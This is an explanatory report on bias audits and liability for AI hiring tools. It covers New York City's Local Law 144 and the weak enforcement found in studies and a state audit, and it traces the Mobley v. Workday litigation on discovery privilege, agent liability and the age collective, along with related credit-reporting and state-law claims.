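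Such differences arise easily because employers hire for different jobs, attract different applicants and set different cutoff scores. Gerchick and colleagues found it was often impossible to tell how much of an employer's own data was in its posted audit. The reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from HireVue, a video-interview vendor, seemed to include results from the same analyses.

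Some vendors and auditors claimed much more than these calculations can support. The same researchers quote a vendor that wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases." The public version of that audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. A dashboard for another vendor, Beamery, showed every result in green for "clear," though the audit had used only test data. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

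Other audit firms described their products more carefully. DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* accurately describes the audit as an annual calculation of adverse-impact ratios by an independent firm. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) promote software from their firm, Eticas, that streamlines compliance with the city's law. They also call the law's tests a minimum and list problems with its metrics and the reliability of the data.

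### What happened in New York City

Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. The law also sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.50 and still comply.

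In the best-known early study, *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

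The 95% without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may also be waiting for an auditor, have posted the report somewhere hard to find, or have kept an unfavorable report private. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell how many of the employers without a posted audit should have posted one. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

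The missing postings show that the law gave job seekers little usable information. They also make the published results hard to trust as a sample. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted reports were below 0.80, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These findings are consistent with employers withholding bad results, though Wright and colleagues acknowledged that their data could not prove it.

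The later, larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues looks less favorable, because 53% of its audits had at least one ratio below 0.80. This contradicts the earlier figure less than it seems to, since a single audit can contain a dozen or more ratios, many of them for small groups, and often has one low ratio even when most are high. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

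A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The auditors interviewed officials, reviewed records and made test calls to the city's 311 complaint line. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department relies mainly on complaints to find violations, but *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports the Comptroller's finding that complaints were extremely rare and that the department had not looked into why.

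The Comptroller also rechecked 32 companies whose audits the department had reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential violations in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence and public posting. Timko and Schmidt explain that the 32 companies were drawn from lists of those that had published audits, so the comparison shows that the department missed defects in posted audits but does not measure violations among the much larger number of employers that posted nothing.

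The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations fully and one partly. DLA Piper told employers that they might face stricter enforcement, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. That may be right for employers with flawed audits. Employers that post nothing seem to face less risk, because the department refused to create a process for finding violations without a complaint and did not promise to fully investigate those the Comptroller had identified.

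### Whether testing helps or hurts in court

Testing lets an employer fix a problem before rejecting thousands of people. CDF Labor Law called regular, well-documented testing the best way to catch a problem before a plaintiff or regulator does. Testing can also help in a lawsuit, because a sound analysis showing no meaningful gap among the employer's own applicants answers the first step of a disparate-impact claim.

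If the analysis does show a gap, however, the audit is no defense. The employer must then justify the tool, which takes validation evidence that a bias audit does not contain. Title VII has no provision that excuses an employer for having commissioned an audit. Wright and colleagues noted that no federal body had created a safe harbor for audits under local laws either. (California's rules do make anti-bias testing relevant evidence in claims under state law.)

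Critics of routine testing worry about the record it creates. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.65 gives rejected applicants a statistic that they could otherwise obtain only through a lawsuit. Wright and colleagues calculated that ignoring Local Law 144 would cost at most $547,500 a year in penalties, and pointed out that a discrimination suit can cost much more. A cautious lawyer might advise a client not to post. But avoiding tests altogether is also risky. CDF Labor Law warned that a plaintiff or agency may be able to infer adverse impact from an employer's failure to keep the data.

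The critics also object that fixing a tool can itself be discriminatory. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, New Haven discarded the results of firefighters' exams that minority candidates had passed at about half the white rate, far below the four-fifths threshold. The Supreme Court accepted that this gap was enough to begin a disparate-impact case, but to justify discarding the results, the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative. A failed bias audit alone therefore does not justify throwing out the results of applicants of a particular race.

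In *Ricci*, the Court left employers free to consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. If a vendor finds that its model penalizes gaps in employment, and that such gaps do not predict performance, it can stop counting them for all future applicants. This is much easier to defend than adding points to one group's scores or giving it a lower cutoff. The 1991 Act expressly bans both when done because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Some changes fall in between, such as retraining a model specifically to narrow a racial gap. The line between designing a test and changing its results is also less clear when a vendor updates its software while applications are coming in. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion makes a challenge to such changes more likely, but it doesn't make every improvement disparate treatment.

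### The May 2026 order in *Mobley v. Workday*

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the plaintiffs allege that Workday's screening tools disadvantage applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. During discovery, they asked for the data, code and results of Workday's internal bias tests. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to produce them. She considered the tests relevant because they had some value as evidence of disparate impact, but held that attorney-client privilege protected them.

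Privilege normally covers what a client and lawyer tell each other, but not the underlying facts. The plaintiffs argued that test data and code written by engineers were facts. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Beeler relied on three features of Workday's testing: its lawyers had curated the data, the overall purpose was legal advice rather than business use, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. Lawyers' choices about what to compare can reveal their thinking about a case, so she treated the selection as privileged. The privilege did not extend to raw applicant records. According to PYMNTS's summary of an article by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright, Workday had to produce the historical data underlying its bias audits.

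The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet." Beeler disagreed, because publicly mentioning that tests exist is different from relying on their results in the lawsuit. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* warns that a company would risk losing the privilege if it cited favorable results in its defense.

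This limits how far other employers can copy Workday. An audit whose summary the employer must publish is unlikely to be privileged, and Houston Harbaugh advises keeping regulatory testing separate from testing for legal advice. Involving a lawyer in name only may not protect an audit either. Favro, in *AI Governance*, contrasts the ruling with a 2025 copyright case against OpenAI, in which the court refused to protect a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs because it was a business document. District Judge Rita Lin left Beeler's order in place on June 24, 2026, but it does not bind other courts. The order gives companies more reason to test candidly with their lawyers, but it also makes applicants less likely to learn the results.

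Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, which the plaintiffs wanted so they could compare selection rates. A party must produce only what it possesses or controls, and under Workday's contracts the customers own these records and can go to court to stop their disclosure. But Beeler ordered Workday to hand over its own workforce demographic reports and federal contractor compliance documents, because Workday uses the same tools in its hiring. The workforce reports will be little use for the age claims, since the standard federal form, the EEO-1, records race and sex but not age.

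The plaintiffs have to go to Workday's customers, the employers, for their records. Some employers they had already subpoenaed told them to ask Workday instead, according to Maatman and colleagues, and Beeler encouraged the parties to work out the problem together. CDF Labor Law warned employers that they may have to produce such data themselves, even in a suit that names only the vendor.

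## Whether the vendor or the employer is liable

Under Title VII an employer can be liable for the disparate impact of a tool that a vendor built, as the EEOC said in 2023. It is less clear whether applicants can also sue the vendor.

Vendors argue that they supply software and their customers make the decisions. Workday (2025) compared its recruiting product to Microsoft Word in a court brief, arguing that every customer buys the same product, chooses which features to turn on, and can read any application whatever the software reports about it. Plaintiffs reply that a vendor whose software screens applicants is doing part of the employer's job and is therefore the employer's agent. Bradford Newman, the Baker McKenzie lawyer who said in 2023 that vendors seldom disclose how they test, also complained that they demand indemnity from customers. An employer that agrees to this takes on the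 cost of defects it had no chance to look for.

### What an indemnity clause changes

Indemnity is a promise to cover another party's legal losses. Suppose a court orders an employer to pay rejected applicants $2 million because of a vendor's tool, and the vendor has promised to indemnify the employer up to $300,000. The employer owes the applicants the full $2 million and can recover $300,000 from the vendor. If the employer had instead indemnified the vendor, it could have to pay for a lawsuit that the applicants brought only against the vendor. The applicants can collect from whichever company the court held liable, because they never agreed to the indemnity contract.

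The wording of the indemnity clause matters because Title VII gives a defendant little else to use to recover its losses from others. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer liable under the statute could not make the unions that had agreed to the discriminatory terms contribute to the cost. A court may refuse to enforce even a clear clause. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let a developer pass all its liability under the ADA and the Fair Housing Act to its architect, partly because the developer would then have less reason to comply. That case was about accessible buildings, and a court might not extend it to hiring software.

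### *Mobley v. Workday*, 2023 and 2024

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onward and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers, arguing that Workday was an "employment agency," a type of business that Title VII regulates separately. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to amend it. He then added the theories that Workday was the employers' agent and that it was an "indirect employer" able to interfere in applicants' dealings with the hiring companies.

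EEOC (2024) supported all three theories in an amicus brief, a filing by a non-party. The agency took no position on whether Workday had discriminated, and the brief appears to have been its first on AI bias, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Case Tests EEOC Definition of Employment Agency*. About six pages of the brief cover the employment-agency theory, and two cover the agent theory. GovExec's *EEOC says HR software company Workday should face bias claims in lawsuit* (2024) quotes the agency's argument that Workday's tools plausibly perform "precisely the same screening and referral functions" as a traditional employment agency.

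In July 2024, Lin disagreed with the EEOC that Workday could be an employment agency. She explained in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) that an employment agency "procures" workers, which means finding them, while Mobley had found the jobs himself. But she accepted the agent theory. Title VII, the ADA and the age discrimination statute all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeals courts elsewhere had held outside parties liable when an employer delegated one of its traditional functions to them, and rejecting applicants is such a function. Lin did not need to decide whether Workday was also an indirect employer.

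Lin distinguished software that takes part in a decision from software that only carries one out. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the employer chose the criterion. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools used machine learning to recommend some applicants and reject others. She saw no reason in the statutes to treat using such tools differently from hiring an outside firm whose staff read résumés.

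At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer conceded that the employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that without agent liability, apparently nobody would be liable. This is a good argument for reading "agent" broadly, but it fits Mobley's case less well. Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he alleged no facts showing intent. That left disparate impact, for which an employer can be liable without knowing what its software does. But without agent liability, Mobley would in practice have to bring that claim against one employer after another.

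Epstein Becker Green noted that the ruling did not address how far an employer is liable for relying on a vendor. The firm advised both sides to review their contracts, and suggested that vendors might reduce their risk by making sure customers always control how the tool is used.

### The collective action

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers applicants aged 40 and over who were "denied employment recommendations" since September 24, 2020. Applicants fit that description if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received the result or Workday rejected them automatically.

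Workday argued that it does not recommend applicants. Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong," "good," "fair" or "low." An applicant rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation. She left the parties to work out whether "good" or "fair" would count too. She also held that everyone in the group shared the central question of whether the system disadvantages people over 40, regardless of how much weight each employer gave the scores.

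The standard at this stage is low, and the order's only effect was that eligible people would be notified of the suit. Many accounts nevertheless emphasized the 1.1 billion applications. Lin quoted Workday's lawyers as saying that this many had been "rejected using Workday," but the company stated in its sworn declaration only that customers received more than 1.1 billion between 2020 and 2024. The lawyers had extrapolated the number of rejections from the plaintiffs' estimate of 266 million applications and 24 million job offers in 2023. Neither the number received nor the number rejected is a count of people, since one person can apply hundreds of times, and neither shows how many applications the AI scored.

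In July 2025, Lin expanded the collective to cover features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before. According to Chang's essay *Algorithm as Agent* (*Stanford Law Review Online*, 2026), Workday argued that HiredScore was a separate product built on separate technology. Lin included it because it served the same function, and postponed the question of whether its scoring was materially different. To exclude a customer from the collective, Workday had to show that the customer had received no scores or rankings, or had never used the AI features to score or screen anyone.

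The plaintiffs widened the suit again by adding three named applicants, sex discrimination claims and claims under California law, according to Duane Morris, a law firm that represents employers. In March 2026 Lin let most of the challenged federal claims continue but dismissed one cancer survivor's ADA claim because it lacked facts about how Workday's products had worked against that applicant, according to HR Dive. On June 22 she kept the California claims, holding that Workday's headquarters in the state was a sufficient basis for them, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a running list of news on the case. She later refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling before the case ends.

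In September 2026 the plaintiffs also asked Lin to certify class actions, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). A class is harder to certify than a preliminary collective, and it can bind people who never signed up. The court must also find that the plaintiffs' lawyers can represent the class adequately. That may be a problem, because Law360 reported that Lin said in January that the evidence indicated the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel."

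Workday opposed the classes on November 10 and moved to decertify the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's arguments, drawing on the two filings and a Reuters report. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It also argues that the tools at issue came from two companies and learned from different data, and that each customer configured them separately. Finally, it adds that the plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not.

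The comparison of employers is good evidence against treating a rejection through Workday as proof of rejection by its AI. It does not show that older and younger applicants fared equally well at the 112 employers, because that would require the employers' applicant records. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data from discovery did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Those are serious weaknesses for the plaintiffs, though the May 2026 discovery order probably contributed to them by leaving customers' records with the customers.

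Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If she decertifies the collective, its members would have to sue individually, and few would find that worth the expense. She would not be deciding whether the software discriminates, and no court has found that it does. In 2024 Lin had to assume Mobley's allegations were true, and in 2025 she asked only whether the group's claims were plausibly similar.

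### How much the case depends on the EEOC

The EEOC's 2024 brief cited its technical assistance on hiring algorithms, which the agency later deleted, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted. But Lin rejected the theory the EEOC had given the most space, and she based the agent theory on the statutes and earlier decisions, so her reasoning would not be affected if the agency now disowned its brief.

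The age claim is more open to legal challenge. Workday argued that after *Loper Bright* job applicants can no longer bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination statute. Lin had relied on *Rabin v. PricewaterhouseCoopers*, a 2017 decision of the same district court that allowed such claims, and Workday said that decision rested on deference to the EEOC. HR Dive reported that Lin ruled in March 2026 that *Rabin* had not depended on deference, and that she could still find the EEOC's longstanding view persuasive under *Skidmore*.

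That answer is sound on deference, but the text of the age statute may still be a problem for the plaintiffs. Its disparate-impact provision mentions only employees, while Title VII's main one also mentions "applicants for employment." The Seventh and Eleventh Circuit appeals courts, each sitting with all its judges, have held that the age provision does not cover applicants' disparate-impact claims. The Ninth Circuit's appeals court, which covers California, could agree with them once the case reaches it. Mobley's race and disability claims would survive such a ruling, and the California age claims might too.

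Some commentary has extended Workday's argument about age to the whole case. Chang argues this is a mistake, because "agent" is an old common-law term that Title VII leaves undefined. In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co. v. Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress normally intends such terms to keep their common-law meaning. On Chang's view, *Loper Bright* helps the plaintiffs, because judges must apply that meaning whatever the EEOC now thinks.

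Chang is right that the agent theory does not depend on the EEOC. But the essay goes too far in presenting the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of the common law, as the foundation of Lin's ruling. Lin did not cite it. She asked whether employers had delegated a traditional function to Workday, which is a simpler test than the *Restatement*'s.

### Objections to the agent theory

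The *Restatement* requires an agent to be subject to the principal's control, but an employer usually cannot see or direct how a vendor's model ranks people. Chang replies that a *right* to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can reconfigure or disable features, audit the results, overrule individual recommendations and end the contract. But customers of ordinary office software have similar powers, so only what the employer delegated can distinguish Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet. A higher court that insisted on actual control could therefore reject the theory, especially since Lin herself noted that Workday was not alleged to be under its customers' tight control.

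She made that remark while rejecting Workday's argument from *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993). In *Miller*, the Ninth Circuit held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII, even though the statute covers "any agent." Workday argued that the phrase only makes employers liable for their agents' actions. Lin held that Workday had raised this argument too late and that it would fail anyway. The *Miller* court wanted to spare individuals with limited resources, and it expected employers to stop their own staff from discriminating. Neither reason applies well to a company whose software is used by more than 11,500 organizations. Still, *Miller* interpreted the same words, and the Ninth Circuit has not yet decided whether they make an outside company liable.

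A vendor might also object that it is an independent contractor. This is the weakest objection, because a contractor can also be an agent, and Chang notes that the label in a contract does not determine the vendor's legal status.

The dispute is harder to resolve for tools that advise a recruiter. Chang would ask whether recruiters weigh the advice or almost always follow it. This is a sensible test of who makes the decision, but the answer could differ between employers. That is close to Workday's argument that agency can only be judged job by job. A broad definition of an agent's role makes a nationwide case easier to manage but includes tools that some recruiters ignore.

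Mobley's early-morning rejection may not have involved AI. Workday says customers can set simple rules, such as rejecting everyone unwilling to relocate, and the software then sends the rejection emails at any hour without using AI. If such a rule rejected him, Workday's role would be comparable to a spreadsheet provider's under Lin's distinction. Her 2025 order excludes people the software screened only by criteria the employer had selected.

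Software companies also object to the burden. A vendor may have thousands of customers hiring for different jobs, and Workday's contracts normally bar it from looking at their applicants' confidential data. A vendor could therefore be liable for differences in selection rates that it cannot see. Chang responds that staffing agencies and recruiters have been subject to agent liability for decades, but the three decisions the essay cites in support involved a city personnel board and two benefit plans. The better answer is that vendors write their own contracts, so a company that sells automated screening can ask its customers for the data needed to test it and can charge for the risk.

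### Credit-reporting law and state rules

Other plaintiffs have avoided the agency question. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court in January 2026, plaintiffs whose lawyers include former EEOC chair Jenny Yang sued an AI hiring company under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California statute. The federal act regulates companies that assemble reports on people for uses such as hiring. If an applicant's AI score is such a report, the employer must tell the applicant that it will obtain one, get the applicant's permission, and provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. The reporting company must let people dispute errors.

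Chang suggests that the lawyers chose this route because Eightfold only makes recommendations to recruiters, so it would be harder to call an agent. The lawyers also do not have to prove a disparity between groups, so they do not need the applicant data that the plaintiffs in *Mobley* lack. The drawback is that a company could comply fully with credit-reporting law and still sell a tool with a disparate impact. Applicants would learn their scores and could correct mistakes in them, but an accurate score can still put older applicants at a disadvantage.

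California has dealt with vendors directly. Its employment regulations of October 2025 define an agent as anyone acting on an employer's behalf "to exercise a function traditionally exercised by the employer," including through an automated decision system. The regulations agree with Lin's order and the *Mobley* plaintiffs' latest complaint, but the regulators and the plaintiffs both finished their texts after Lin had ruled, so these are hardly the three independent sources that Chang counts. California's position has a firmer basis in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), in which the state's Supreme Court held that a business acting as an employer's agent can itself be liable under California's employment discrimination law. The June 2026 ruling in *Mobley* is therefore important. If California law applies to Workday because the company is based there, the plaintiffs have a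 basis for vendor liability that does not depend on how federal courts read Title VII.

Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims. Mills calls it the strictest employer-liability provision in any state. That probably overstates the change, because employers already could not defend a disparate-impact claim under Title VII by blaming their software. The rule may help by ending that argument early in a case. As Mills describes it, though, the rule applies to employers, so an applicant suing the vendor would need another legal basis.
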